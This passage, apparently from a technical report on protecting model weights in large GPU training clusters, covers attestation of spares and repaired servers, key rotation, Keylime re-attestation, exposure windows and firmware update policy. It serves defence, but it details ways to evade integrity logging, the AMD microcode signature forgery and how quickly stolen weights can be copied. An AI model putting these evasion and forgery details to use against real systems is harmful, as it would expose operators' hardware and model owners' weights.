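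A spare that has been waiting offers older evidence. Suppose the operator always keeps *s* spares, uses the oldest first and replaces *r* machines a day. Each spare then waits on average

*s* / *r* days.

If the operator keeps six spares and uses the oldest first, a spare would wait about 18 hours before joining the run, at Llama 3's rate of 7.8 unexpected interruptions a day. An attacker who broke into the spare soon after it booted would have most of that time to prepare. If the operator used the newest first, some spares could wait for weeks.

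Giving spares the keys early would also increase the number of machines that hold them, but replacing failed machines would increase it more. If each failed server were replaced by one new to the run, 2,467 servers would have held keys by the end of the 54 days, 20% more than at the start. If one server in 10,000 were compromised, the chance that at least one compromised server held the keys would rise from 19% to 22%.

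The best policy is probably to boot and attest spares in advance but withhold the keys until a spare is needed, then check it again with a new nonce. The second check takes about a second if the verifier is fast and examines the GPUs together. It won't detect an intruder who changed only the spare's running memory, so the operator should also reboot idle spares regularly. An owner can't keep a spare idle by marking its GPUs as not ready, because according to NVIDIA, doing this after attestation prevents the driver from loading until the whole virtual machine is reset.

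Attesting a spare on demand causes no extra delay when an interruption is planned, because the spare can boot and pass attestation before the old machine stops. *TrainMover* (2024) distinguishes planned interruptions from sudden failures because the operator has advance notice of them.

The number of spares depends on how quickly the operator can refill the pool. Wan and colleagues calculated how many machines were likely to fail together and kept enough spares for 99% of cases, which came to four for a job with 1,024 machines. For Llama 3's failure rate, let *m* be the average number of failures in the time it takes to prepare a new spare. If failures are independent, the operator needs the smallest *s* for which

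Σ<sub>*j*=0</sub><sup>*s*</sup> e<sup>−*m*</sup> *m*<sup>*j*</sup> / *j*! ≥ 0.99.

If preparation takes two hours, three spares are enough. If it takes a day, because staff investigate each machine before admitting it, the operator needs 15. ByteDance also sometimes removes a whole pipeline group when it can't tell which machine is at fault. In a 9,600-GPU job this can remove eight machines at once, of which usually only one or two are faulty. An operator that does this needs at least eight spares ready.

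### Why each replacement needs new group keys

As with CCF, removing a machine from the membership list doesn't erase the keys in its memory. In one of NVIDIA's acceptance tests, the model's owner disables a key, and decryption should then fail the next time the workload boots or starts. A machine that already has the key can presumably keep using it.

A removed machine may still work. In one case at ByteDance, the system removed six machines after a hang, and several days of stress tests showed that two were defective. The other four still worked but were outside the job. If they had held a group key that was still in use, anyone who controlled them could have decrypted the run's traffic or rejoined the run under the machines' old identities.

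The membership service should therefore generate a new random key for every version of the list and encrypt it separately to each current member. It must not derive the new key from the old one, for example by setting

*K*<sub>*v*+1</sub> = *H*(*K*<sub>*v*</sub>),

because the removed machine could do the same calculation. Every message between servers should carry the version number, so that receivers can reject anything sent under an old key. A synchronous run can change keys while it restarts, when no gradients are in transit. With Meta's replicas, the healthy ones would change between steps.

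For a cluster of 2,048 servers, 419 changes require about 858,000 short encrypted messages over 54 days, which is a small amount of work. Getting every server to agree on the new version may take more engineering. In simulations of 100,000 GPUs, an early version of Meta's service for agreeing on which replicas are healthy took 9 seconds, and Meta later cut this to 0.7 seconds.

Even with new keys, a server removed from the Llama 3 run would still have held a sixteenth of the model, about 25 billion parameters, as of its removal. Each checkpoint needs its own encryption key to keep that server from reading later versions. Meta's replica system saves to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so this would mean requesting a new key roughly twice an hour.

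Local disks also need protection. ByteDance's machines store backup checkpoints for each other, partly on their local drives, so a server sent for repair can carry other servers' pieces of the model. Those backups are safe with a repair technician only if they are encrypted and the keys were never stored on the drive.

### What a repaired machine must prove

The safest rule is to treat a repaired server as a new one. It should reboot, pass the full attestation with a new nonce and receive only current keys. A replacement GPU has a new device identity, which the owner should add to the inventory only after confirming the repair through a separate record. Otherwise an attacker could pass off any substitution as a repair.

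Attestation can't prove that the server's old keys are gone, because someone could have copied them while it was out of the cluster. If the cluster changed its keys when the server left, those copies are useless for current traffic.

A reboot also clears faults that attestation would miss. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier workloads can leave a GPU in confidential mode running slowly while it reports 100% utilisation, so they rebooted before every measurement.

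The repaired server should also pass a hardware test, since a faulty GPU can run the correct firmware. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, seven hosts caused all 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption. If such a server returns after passing attestation alone, it may soon fail again and require another replacement and change of keys.

### Spares and swapped parts inside a 72-GPU rack

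A spare server elsewhere in the building can't join a rack's NVLink network, so a developer using 72-GPU racks may want spares inside each rack. A job could use 64 GPUs per rack and keep the other eight, on two compute trays, in reserve. A run the size of Llama 3's, with about 16,000 working GPUs, would then need 256 racks instead of 228, about 12% more, whereas six spare servers add only 0.3% to a cluster of eight-GPU machines. The developer could instead replace a whole rack when one tray fails, but would then have to attest 18 compute trays and move the work of 72 GPUs.

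The spare trays are already connected to the switches, so the operator should keep them out of the job's NVLink partition until they are needed. The verifier can then attest the spare tray and check a new signed partition list before the tray receives any keys. If the partition uses a shared encryption key, that key should change too.

In January 2026 NVIDIA announced maintenance features for its Vera Rubin racks that would make swaps faster and more frequent. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* (2026) reports that a rack can keep running while technicians remove a switch tray, and that operators can run GPU diagnostics without taking the rack offline. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026), a compute tray in the earlier GB300 rack took about 100 minutes to assemble, and the new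 design is 18 times faster to assemble and service, which would bring the time below six minutes.

After a swap, the evidence from the parts that stayed in place is still valid, because they haven't rebooted and their firmware is the same. Any result that describes the rack as a whole becomes invalid, because it includes the removed part and omits its replacement. The verifier has to attest the new part and repeat the affected connection checks. If each GPU connects to all 18 switch chips, as in the earlier example of a GB200 rack, a new compute tray with four GPUs affects 72 of the 1,296 GPU-switch pairs, and a new switch tray with two chips affects 144.

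The harder problem is timing. A new compute tray has to boot before it can join the job, so the broker can withhold its keys until it passes attestation. A new switch tray might start carrying traffic between GPUs that already have their keys. If the GPUs encrypt data for each other, only ciphertext passes through the switch and the check can wait a few minutes. But Vera Rubin's switches can also do calculations on the data passing through them, such as adding up gradients, which requires reading the data. A tray used this way must pass attestation before any traffic reaches it.

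NVIDIA doesn't appear to have said whether the rack blocks traffic through a new switch tray until a verifier approves the tray. Until NVIDIA explains this, an owner who relies on the switches should move the job off the rack before a swap and attest the whole rack again afterwards, even though this gives up the zero downtime NVIDIA advertises.

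## Checking machines again while the run continues

Meta replaced at most 419 servers after unexpected failures in the Llama 3 run, so most of the original 2,048 probably stayed in place for all 54 days. Attesting each machine only when it joins would have meant checking those servers once. Re-attestation, a fresh check of a machine that has already joined, can shorten the time an intruder has, but only if the intrusion changes something the new evidence covers.

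### How Keylime monitors a server

Keylime is open-source software that attests servers repeatedly through their TPMs. Schear, Cable and colleagues built the first version at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for companies that rent cloud servers, and described it in *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud* (2016). Keylime has three main parts. An agent on each server collects signed measurements from the TPM. A registrar records the TPM's signing key after confirming that a known manufacturer made the TPM. A verifier sends each agent a new nonce at regular intervals and checks the reply against the owner's policy.

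The first successful check also unlocks the server's secrets. The owner splits the decryption key *K* into two parts,

*K* = *U* ⊕ *V*,

where ⊕ combines the parts bit by bit and neither part reveals anything about *K* alone. The owner sends *U* straight to the server, and the verifier sends *V* only if the server passes. Someone who broke into the verifier therefore couldn't decrypt the secrets. The server discards *V* after use, so it has to pass again whenever it reboots.

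Keylime keeps checking a machine after boot by using Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Under a typical IMA policy, the kernel hashes each program or library before running it, writes the hash to a log and adds it to a TPM register. The agent sends the log with the signed register value. The verifier recalculates the register value from the log, which exposes any deleted or altered entry, and then compares each hash with a list of permitted files. If an intruder installs and runs a new program, the next check should fail.

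When a server fails a check, the verifier sends a signed revocation notice to the other servers. According to the Keylime manual (2026), the failed server can't be trusted to act on the notice, so its peers have to cut it off, for example by rejecting its certificate or blocking its network address. In a training cluster, the membership service would do this by giving every other member a new group key.

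### Speed and later use

In the 2016 tests, Keylime could detect a violation in as little as 110 milliseconds on a server with a virtual TPM and 781 milliseconds on one with a physical TPM. Most of the 781 milliseconds was the TPM's signing time. One verifier could check up to 2,500 replies a second, enough to cover 2,048 servers in less than a second. The verifier test used simulated servers that returned a prepared reply without waiting for a TPM, so it measured only the verifier's speed.

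Schear and colleagues also moved the verifier away from the servers, as an owner who distrusts the operator would. The verifier checked 937 replies a second with a network round trip of 4 milliseconds, and 141 a second with a round trip of 150 milliseconds. Even at the slower rate, checking 2,048 servers once would take about 15 seconds, so a distant verifier could still check them all every hour.

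Later tests gave similar results. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports detection in under a second on rented physical servers. Keylime could then revoke the server's network and disk keys. Logging every program during a large software build caused no noticeable slowdown. *TPM-Attest* (2026) proposes a similar check against cheating in online games, and its comparison lists Keylime's repeat checks as taking under three seconds.

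Keylime is also used in production. IBM runs it on thousands of cloud servers, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Success of MIT-LL’s cloud server security technology now includes endorsement* (2021), and Peters and Almasi (2021) connect that deployment to IBM's compliance requirements. Red Hat added Keylime to Enterprise Linux 9.1, according to SoS-VO's *Lincoln Laboratory’s Cloud Security Software Is Released Into Red Hat Enterprise Linux*. SUSE (2025) publishes a guide to using it on Linux Micro. None of these sources describes a training cluster.

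### What the integrity log leaves out

The log records files, so it misses an attack that changes only a running program's memory. It also depends on the kernel that writes it, so an intruder who takes over the kernel could run a new program and leave it out of the log. The entries written before the intrusion would still be correct, and the TPM's signature would still be valid. *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for runtime checks on Arm processors, points out that many extensions of IMA also depend on the kernel in this way.

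The policy can also leave gaps. Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, warned Linux developers in 2025 that the log may not include everything that ran, partly because policies can exclude whole filesystems. Keylime's sample policy excludes temporary files held in memory and the filesystem that containers normally use. Training software usually runs in containers, so an owner who copied this policy could miss changes to the training program.

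*PRA-TLS* (2026) summarises work by Ruffin and colleagues, who found five ways for attackers to evade detection based on IMA. They also found that unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail attestation. Policies that adjust automatically reduce both problems. The owner of a training cluster can also build one software image and forbid updates between planned interruptions, which makes the list of permitted files much shorter and more stable than on an ordinary cloud server.

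The 2016 design also assumes an attacker who wants lasting access and therefore has to change the code that a server loads or runs. Someone who wants a single copy of the weights may need access for only a minute and might never install anything.

### What a second check adds on confidential hardware

A confidential virtual machine can ask its CPU for a new signed report while it runs. On AMD CPUs, the report's main measurement describes the virtual machine at launch and stays the same afterwards. Intel's reports also include registers to which software can add measurements later, as it can with a TPM. But unless something inside the virtual machine records new events in those registers, a second Intel report gives no more information about the running software than the first.

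GPU evidence has a similar limit. If an intruder gets into the owner's virtual machine and starts a different program on the GPU, the 64 hashes in an H100's report presumably won't change. A second check can still confirm that the same GPU is present, its certificates are valid, debugging is off and confidential mode is on. It can also catch firmware revoked since the first check.

Checking the GPU's mode matters most after a reset. Gu and colleagues found that a change to the confidential-mode setting takes effect only when the GPU next resets. According to NVIDIA's patents, a reset also deletes the GPU's session keys and wipes its memory. An operator therefore can't turn off protection in the middle of a training step without crashing the job. But if the virtual machine recovered the GPU and carried on without a new check, it could load the weights into an unprotected device. The broker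 should require fresh evidence after every GPU reset, even if the next scheduled check is minutes away.

It is unclear which of the 64 values can change without a reset, or how much a query slows a busy GPU in confidential mode. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence checks suggest that a busy GPU can answer a query, but they don't cover GPUs in confidential mode. An owner could measure the slowdown by timing training steps on one server with and without a query. A one-second pause every hour would take up less than 0.03% of the run.

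To learn what has run since launch, the owner needs something like IMA inside the virtual machine. According to its manual, Keylime supports only TPM-based evidence so far, but *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) works around this by giving an AMD confidential virtual machine a virtual TPM and running Keylime on it. The agent registered using the CPU's attestation report instead of a TPM manufacturer's certificate, and the rest of Keylime's procedure needed no changes. Linking the TPM to the CPU's evidence is important because there is no certification programme for virtual TPMs. If the cloud provider runs the virtual TPM, a customer normally has only the provider's word that it works correctly.

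### The exposure window

Suppose an intruder breaks into a server just after it passes a check, and the next check can detect the intrusion. The intruder then has

*W* = *I* + *d* + *r*,

where *I* is the interval between checks, *d* is the time the verifier takes to detect the problem and *r* is the time needed to cut the server off. For hourly checks, take the earlier slow estimate of 66 seconds to check a server's eight GPUs, and allow 30 seconds to distribute new keys:

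*W* = 60 + 1.1 + 0.5 ≈ 62 minutes.

An intruder who arrived at a random moment would have about 32 minutes on average.

That is plenty of time to steal weights. A server in Llama 3's layout holds a sixteenth of the model, or about 51 gigabytes, which would take about 40 seconds to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. The attacker would keep the copy even if the server's keys were revoked afterwards.

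Limiting outgoing traffic would help more than checking every few minutes. If a firewall limited each server to sending 10 megabits a second out of the cluster, the same copy would take over 11 hours, and hourly checks could stop it when about 9% had been sent. This works only if the intruder doesn't control the firewall, so it can protect an operator against outsiders but not a tenant who distrusts the operator.

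But if the intrusion doesn't change the evidence, *W* has no upper limit. Rebooting removes an intruder whose code exists only in memory, although the same bug could let them back in. Meta had 47 planned interruptions in 54 days, so rebooting every server at each one would have cleared the cluster's memory about every 28 hours on average.

### Scheduled checks, checkpoints and expiring credentials

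More frequent checks need more verifiers. At 1.16 seconds per GPU, checking 16,384 GPUs every hour needs six verifier processes. Checking them every minute needs 317, and checking them at Keylime's default interval of two seconds would need about 9,500. To reduce the number of verifiers, an owner could check the GPUs less often than the CPU and the integrity log, since the GPU evidence is less likely to change.

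**Checking at each checkpoint** fits the run's schedule. Meta's replica system saves a checkpoint about every 33 minutes, and the key broker could refuse a server the key for the next one until the server passed its check. If a check failed, the developer would also know which checkpoint came before it, and could return to that one if an intruder might have tampered with the training. But an intruder can predict when these checks will happen, so the owner should add others at random times.

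A server with a short-lived credential drops out of the run unless it keeps passing attestation. Under ordinary revocation, it stays in until someone removes it, and an attacker can delay that by blocking the revocation notice. Keylime has an experimental mode that uses short-lived credentials between the agent and the verifier. The agent holds a token that lasts 180 seconds by default, and each attestation can extend it. A training cluster could apply the same rule to the credentials that servers use to obtain group keys, but it would also have to change the group key whenever a credential expired.

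Because credentials expire, the run depends on the verifier to renew them. If a credential lasts *L* minutes and servers renew it every *I* minutes, the run can continue for at least *L* − *I* minutes after the verifier goes down.

| Method | Longest exposure to a detectable intrusion | If the verifier goes down |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly checks | 62 minutes | The run continues without checks |
| A check at each checkpoint | 35 minutes | Servers get no key for the next checkpoint |
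| One-hour credentials, renewed every 20 minutes | 60 minutes, or 22 with immediate revocation | The run continues for at least 40 minutes |

The third method is probably the best basis for a long run, with immediate revocation when a check fails and expiry in case the revocation doesn't get through. The owner should set *L* longer than the longest verifier outage it expects.

### False alarms

Cutting off one healthy server stops all the others in a synchronous run, while it does little harm to a web service. Hourly checks of 2,048 servers add up to about 2.7 million checks in 54 days. If one check in 100,000 failed by mistake, the run would have 27 false alarms. If each stopped training for 17 minutes, the average length of an interruption in Meta's run, the false alarms would waste about 7.5 hours, or 0.6% of the run. Checks every two seconds with the same error rate would cause a false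 alarm about every 98 seconds, and the cluster would hardly train.

Settings alone can cause false alarms. In Keylime's experimental mode, the agent sends evidence every 60 seconds by default, but the verifier's default is to wait only 10 seconds before marking the agent as failed. The verifier then rejects further evidence until the server registers again or an administrator intervenes, so an operator who changed neither setting could have healthy servers shut out. Training software that compiles code as it runs could also set off alarms if it writes program files that aren't on the permitted list.

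The response should depend on the kind of failure. When a server doesn't reply, the likely cause is a network or software fault, so the verifier can try again while the broker withholds new keys. In its standard mode, Keylime retries up to five times by default, and each attempt can wait 60 seconds, so an intruder who silenced the agent could gain more than five minutes. A correctly signed report with a wrong measurement is much stronger evidence of trouble. The owner should cut that server off immediately, even though this interrupts the run, because someone may already be copying the weights out.

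### Attesting what the CPU and GPU actually execute

Researchers are working on evidence that covers a program's behaviour as well as its files. Earlier work showed that an attacker can overflow a buffer in a GPU program and redirect it to other code. The program file stays unmodified, so a hash taken when the program loads doesn't reveal the attack. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, most of them at NVIDIA) describes a system that checks the path a program takes through its code on both the CPU and the GPU.

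WarpGuard first maps the permitted jumps between blocks of code in a GPU program. As the program runs, it records which blocks the GPU enters, and a verifier compares the record with the map. GPU threads run in groups of 32 called warps, and threads in a warp that follow the same path share one entry. WarpGuard also records which GPU program the CPU launched, from where in its own code, and with what settings. This is meant to catch an attacker who substitutes one genuine GPU program for another.

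They reproduced the buffer attack on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, and the verifier detected the forbidden jump. The prototype collected CPU records but did not check them, and a person had to review the record of launches.

WarpGuard is currently too slow to use for training. On eight image-processing models, recording every block made the system 15.5 to 120 times slower. Recording only function calls made it 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, but even a factor of 1.9 would turn a 90-day run into 171 days. Results on a data-centre GPU could differ. WarpGuard also can't handle GPU code that PyTorch and similar frameworks generate during a run, and it trusts the operating system and GPU driver, so it wouldn't detect an intruder who controlled the operating system's kernel. An attacked GPU program might also erase its own record before the CPU collects it, because the record sits in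 memory the program can reach.

Most of the slowdown comes from the software that inserts the recording code. CPUs already have tracing hardware that does the same job with less than 5% overhead. Lindenmeier and colleagues propose adding similar hardware to future GPUs, along with protected storage for the record.

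## Updating firmware across an attested fleet

A repeated check compares a machine with the values its owner expects, and those values have to change when a manufacturer fixes a security flaw. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list new flaws affecting confidential virtual machines on at least seven dates between February 2024 and August 2026. At that rate, there is about an even chance that a new flaw will be announced during a 90-day run. If the owner keeps the old values, vulnerable machines still pass, but if the owner requires the new values before the operator has updated the machines, the run loses servers it needs.

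### A flaw in AMD's microcode check

The flaw known as CVE-2024-56161 is a good case to follow because its dates and version numbers are public. Microcode is the low-level code that tells a processor how to carry out its instructions. AMD corrects it with signed patches, and the processor should reject any patch that AMD didn't sign. Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, quotes Google's explanation of why this check failed. To verify a patch, the processor reduced it to a short digest using CMAC, a function meant for messages between parties who share a secret key. CMAC encrypts a message block by block. With key *K* and message blocks *M*<sub>i</sub>, each step gives

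*C*<sub>i</sub> = *E*<sub>K</sub>(*C*<sub>i−1</sub> ⊕ *M*<sub>i</sub>).

Someone who knows *K* can alter the earlier blocks, calculate the new intermediate value *C*′<sub>i−1</sub>, and set the next block to

*M*′<sub>i</sub> = *M*<sub>i</sub> ⊕ *C*<sub>i−1</sub> ⊕ *C*′<sub>i−1</sub>.

The differences cancel, so the digest is the same and AMD's old signature is still valid. Every processor needed the same key for the check, so a key extracted from one would work on all of them. AMD had used an example key published in a US government standard for its Zen processors, from the first generation to at least the fourth.

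According to AMD, an attacker with administrator access to the host could load malicious microcode and break the confidentiality and integrity of a confidential virtual machine, the protections that a tenant who distrusts the operator is paying for.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google reports the flaw to AMD |
| 13–16 December 2024 | AMD releases fixed firmware for most of its server processors |
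| 17 December 2024 | AMD gives its customers the fix under embargo |
| 21 January 2025 | A Google researcher notices the fix on an ASUS download page |
| 3 February 2025 | AMD and Google disclose the flaw |
| 5 March 2025 | Google publishes full details and tools |
| 7 April 2025 | AMD adds its Zen 5 processors to the affected list |

TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* describes a January leak that gave attackers a hint almost two weeks before the official disclosure.

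AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updates the security processor inside the CPU, so the new check is running before the main cores can try to install a patch. An operating-system update can't deliver the complete fix, which comes in a BIOS upgrade from the server's manufacturer, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* (2025). Google Cloud had fixed its own fleet by the day of disclosure, but MiTAC Computing, a server maker, dated its notice of fixed BIOS versions 10 June 2025, 127 days after disclosure.

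### How the fix appears in the evidence

After an operator installs the new BIOS and reboots, the server's attestation report shows higher version numbers. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines a record with one byte for the security version of each component, including the microcode, the bootloader and the SNP firmware, which manages confidential virtual machines. The CPU derives its signing key from this record and a secret in the chip. Much like Google's Titan chip, it can derive keys for its current and earlier versions but not for later ones. An attacker who stole a signing key from flawed firmware could therefore forge only reports that show the old version.

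AMD's processors keep signing valid reports for old firmware versions, so the key broker won't refuse them until the owner raises the minimum. Google Cloud's minimums for the fix are bootloader 4, SNP firmware 24 and microcode 219, which match AMD's numbers for the "Milan" generation. For the next generation, "Genoa", AMD lists SNP firmware 23 and a microcode version whose last byte is 84. A verifier that applied Milan's minimums to Genoa would reject correctly patched servers, and one that applied Genoa's to Milan could admit a server one version short of the fix. Even Milan and Milan-X, which share a model number and differ only in their stepping, or revision number, have different microcode minimums. The report identifies the exact processor, so a policy can apply the right minimums.

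The comparison must also cover each component separately. Comparing whole records as single large numbers, with the microcode byte first, would rank a server with microcode 220 and SNP firmware 10 above one with microcode 219 and SNP firmware 24, even though the first server's SNP firmware is far too old. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for AMD's reference values, warns that this kind of ordering allows downgrade attacks.

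In a discussion of the flaw on a security mailing list, someone asked how a virtual machine can trust its own check if the attacker controls both the hypervisor and the microcode. Pointard (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, answered that the CPU signs the report. The signature helps only if the verifier runs on another machine, because malicious microcode could change the result of any check made locally. A forged patch might also misreport its own version. The SNP firmware number is probably harder to fake, since the separate security processor supplies it.

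### Preventing a return to old firmware

An operator could install the fix, pass the check and then put the flawed version back. AMD's report lets a verifier guard against this because it contains four version records:

- **Current** is what the CPU is running now.
- **Committed** is the oldest version to which the operator can return.
- **Reported** is the version used to derive the signing key. The operator can hold it back while customers fetch new certificates.
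- **Launch** is what the CPU was running when the virtual machine started or arrived from another host.

A strict policy requires, for every component *j*,

min(current<sub>j</sub>, committed<sub>j</sub>, reported<sub>j</sub>, launch<sub>j</sub>) ≥ minimum<sub>j</sub>.

The committed version prevents rollback to older firmware, as the minimum security versions on NVIDIA's network cards do. A verifier can use the launch version to detect a virtual machine that started on flawed firmware, whose keys someone may have read before the update.

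AMD lets an operator install SNP firmware provisionally and return to the committed version if something goes wrong. But until the operator commits the new version, the CPU won't sign with that version's key. The server therefore can't meet the owner's new minimum while the operator can still roll back. A sensible operator would test the firmware on a few servers outside the run before committing it.

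Intel's protection is similar. Each microcode update has a security version number, and the processor will not load an update with a lower number than the one it already has (Scott_R_Intel, *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Intel's forum).

### Intel's two timetables

AMD publishes its minimums and leaves each verifier to decide when to enforce them. Intel has a formal process called TCB recovery, in which it issues signed reference data that verifiers use to classify servers as up to date or out of date. Under Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, verifiers that request "early" data get each recovery's new rules on the day of disclosure, and those that request "standard" data get them 12 months later.

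| Recovery | Early | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

"Standard" is the default, so in December 2026 a verifier with default settings still classifies a server as up to date if it lacks the February fixes for flaws that Google Cloud rated as high severity. In August 2026, Google Cloud reported further flaws in Intel's firmware that could let a malicious host bypass attestation checks. If Intel follows its usual timetable, verifiers with default settings won't require fixes for them until August 2027.

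Intel delays enforcement because enforcing immediately could deny service to a large share of users whose machines had no update yet. The delay is reasonable for a phone app with millions of users, but the owner of a frontier model would do better to request the early data and write any exceptions into its own policy, where it can see them. All the owner's verifiers also need the same setting. Intel's attestation service applies new data immediately, so the same server could fail there and pass a verifier that uses the default.

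Old processors eventually drop out altogether. After a product's servicing lifetime ends, the next recovery stops Intel's data from giving it any positive result.

### A switch tray in the middle of an update

A server usually has one maker's firmware version to check for its CPU, but a GB200 switch tray contains several components that an operator can update at different times. NVIDIA publishes one set of reference values for the tray's two NVSwitch chips. NVIDIA explains that both should run the same firmware except for brief periods when one has its update before the other. Suppose the operator updates the first chip and then the second:

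| Stage | First chip | Second chip | Matches old file | Matches new file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Old | Old | Yes | No |
| During | New | Old | No | No |
| After | New | New | No | Yes |

In the middle stage, a verifier that compares the tray with a single file will report a failure, even though both chips have genuine firmware. If the verifier accepted either version for each chip, this tray would pass, but so would a tray in which someone had left one chip on flawed firmware for weeks.

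The same thing can happen within a component. Some components store two copies of their firmware in separate flash memories, and the reference file requires the copies to be identical. If a verifier reads the measurements when the operator has rewritten only one copy, it detects a mismatch.

NVIDIA divides the tray's firmware into three update packages. The package for the management controller always includes an image for the FPGA, the tray's reprogrammable chip. The operator has to update both together to match the reference values, but can skip the FPGA if its firmware is the same in the old and new packages. The controller, the FPGA, the CPU's boot firmware and the two switch chips make five components, so there would be 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations of old and new firmware if each could be updated separately. Installing each of the three packages whole allows only 2<sup>3</sup> = 8,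 so any of the other 24 indicates an unfinished update or a more serious problem.

NVIDIA gives no rule for judging a tray in the middle stage. The safest rule is to move the job off the rack before the update, treat the tray as a non-member, and readmit it after all its components match.

### Which versions to accept

The number of combinations grows quickly on a whole machine. With ten components and two permitted versions of each, a server can be in

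2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024

states. A third permitted version raises the number to 59,049. Nobody tests most of these mixtures, and some can't work. In NVIDIA's confidential modes, for example, NVIDIA doesn't support combining a CUDA toolkit with a GPU driver from a different minor release. A new driver may therefore require a new software image, which changes the CPU's evidence as well.

An exact list of complete configurations cuts the 1,024 states to two, all old and all new. If the operator installs the ten updates in a fixed order and the owner wants to accept every stage, the list needs 11 entries. Minimum versions take less work because a single rule also covers future releases, but they rely on newer versions being better.

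| Rule | What it admits wrongly | What it rejects wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| List of complete configurations | A listed version with a newly found flaw, until the owner removes it | A good version that the owner hasn't listed yet |
| List for each component | The same, and untested mixtures | The same |
| Minimum version for each component | A newer version with a new fault | A fix that the maker issues under an older version number |
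| Grace period for old versions | Machines with a known flaw, until the period ends | Machines whose maker delivers the fix too late |

Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't keep out faulty new releases. NVIDIA's firmware 1.6.0 for its eight-GPU Hopper boards made GPUs and NVSwitches more likely to lose their connection to the CPU during a power cycle, and any minimum set before 1.6.0 came out would have allowed it. NVIDIA fixed the fault in 1.7.0.

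Grace periods are hard to set. If a verifier had given AMD servers 30 days from disclosure to update, the period would have ended on 5 March 2025, the day Google released its tools. Servers that depended on MiTAC's June notice would have missed the deadline by three months. A seven-month period would have given those servers time to update, but it would also have admitted unpatched servers for six months after the tools came out.

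The period's start date also matters. Intel's *Platform TCB* includes a sample policy whose seven-month period starts from the date of the server's existing version, not the release of the new one. If a server's version dated from 12 August 2025, its period would have ended on 12 March 2026, only 30 days after Intel's February recovery. The rule is also much looser than a comment in the sample suggests. According to the comment, a server must be both up to date and within the period, but the code accepts a server that meets either condition.

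Intel's data also list the security advisories that apply to a server, so an owner can accept a server with a minor flaw and reject one with a serious flaw. But Intel found that its verification software sometimes omitted advisories, and fixed this only in late 2025. A policy that rejected servers with particular advisories could therefore have accepted a vulnerable server, unless it also required an up-to-date status.

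For a training run, it is probably best to check the owner's software image against an exact list, and CPU and GPU firmware against minimum versions. Any grace period should cover a named flaw and end on a fixed date.

### Late or missing reference files

NVIDIA's reference service has a separate file for each firmware version. If an operator installs a version before NVIDIA publishes its file, the GPU will fail attestation even though the firmware is genuine. The service provides a list of all available files, according to the IETF wiki. An operator can check that list, download the new files, and update and attest one server before updating the rest.

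If a file is missing, the owner can wait, or can record the measurements from a trusted server and use them temporarily. But if that server has malicious firmware, every other server with the same firmware will pass attestation. This option may still be reasonable for an urgent fix if the owner compares several servers that arrived by different routes.

A GPU with outdated firmware can still match its file, because the verifier fetches the file for whichever version the GPU reports. Unless NVIDIA withdraws that file or revokes its certificate, only a minimum version in the owner's policy will keep the GPU out.

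Reference data can also be wrong. Scott_R_Intel acknowledged in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that Intel's early data in May 2025 required a BIOS update on some servers that should have needed only a lighter update, loaded by the operating system. An owner who enforced those data immediately would have rejected servers that had the fix. New firmware may also change the layout of the evidence, as when AMD changed its report format in 2024, so the owner should update the verifiers before the fleet.

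### Why most updates need a reset

A device measures most of its firmware as it boots, so new firmware usually appears in the evidence only after a restart. Some fixes must also take effect before any untrusted software runs. AMD's new signature check, for example, would be of little use if an attacker could load malicious microcode first.

Whether a firmware fix interrupts a training run depends on the fix and on what the server already runs. Intel's February 2026 fix replaces the software module that manages confidential virtual machines. The operator can install it while those machines run if the hypervisor supports this, and otherwise has to restart the server. Several of Intel's August 2025 fixes required a new BIOS. Operators can also replace AMD's SNP firmware while virtual machines run, unless the installed version is too old. *crypto/ccp*, a Linux patch under discussion in July 2026,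 would add a command that confirms whether a particular AMD fix is active after such an update. A live update avoids interrupting the training run, but the operator can't tell from it whether anyone exploited the flaw beforehand.

The restart itself can cause problems. Power-cycling a server on NVIDIA's firmware 1.6.0 could leave a GPU missing, and the operator would then have to reboot again before the server could pass attestation.

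### Rolling an update through a synchronous run

Replacing servers only when they fail would spread a firmware update too slowly. In the Llama 3 run, this would have updated at most 20% of the servers in 54 days. But every interruption stops the whole job, so the operator can also swap out several healthy servers during each one. The operator loads the latest checkpoint onto spares that already have the new firmware, then updates the removed servers while training continues.

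With *N* servers and *s* spares, this takes *N*/*s* rounds. Meta's run had an interruption of some kind every 2.8 hours on average:

| Spares | Rounds | Time to update 2,048 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 342 | 40 days |
| 32 | 64 | 7.4 days |

This adds almost no lost training time if each batch is ready before the next interruption. If the operator can't wait and stops the run for every batch, 64 stops at Meta's average of 17 minutes each waste 18 hours. Stopping once and updating all the servers in parallel might take two hours. Draining machines in turn, the usual method for web services, therefore wastes far more training time when a synchronous run needs an urgent update.

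With Meta's 12-replica design, training never stops completely if the replicas go offline one at a time. If each is offline for two hours, the total loss equals two hours of the whole cluster's work.

A partly updated cluster is also less secure than the percentage of updated servers suggests. In Llama 3's layout, 128 servers hold copies of each sixteenth of the model. Suppose the operator has updated 95% of the servers in random order. The chance that all 128 holders of a particular sixteenth have been updated is 0.95<sup>128</sup>, or about 0.14%. An attacker who could exploit all the servers not yet updated would have about a 98% chance of finding the complete model on them.

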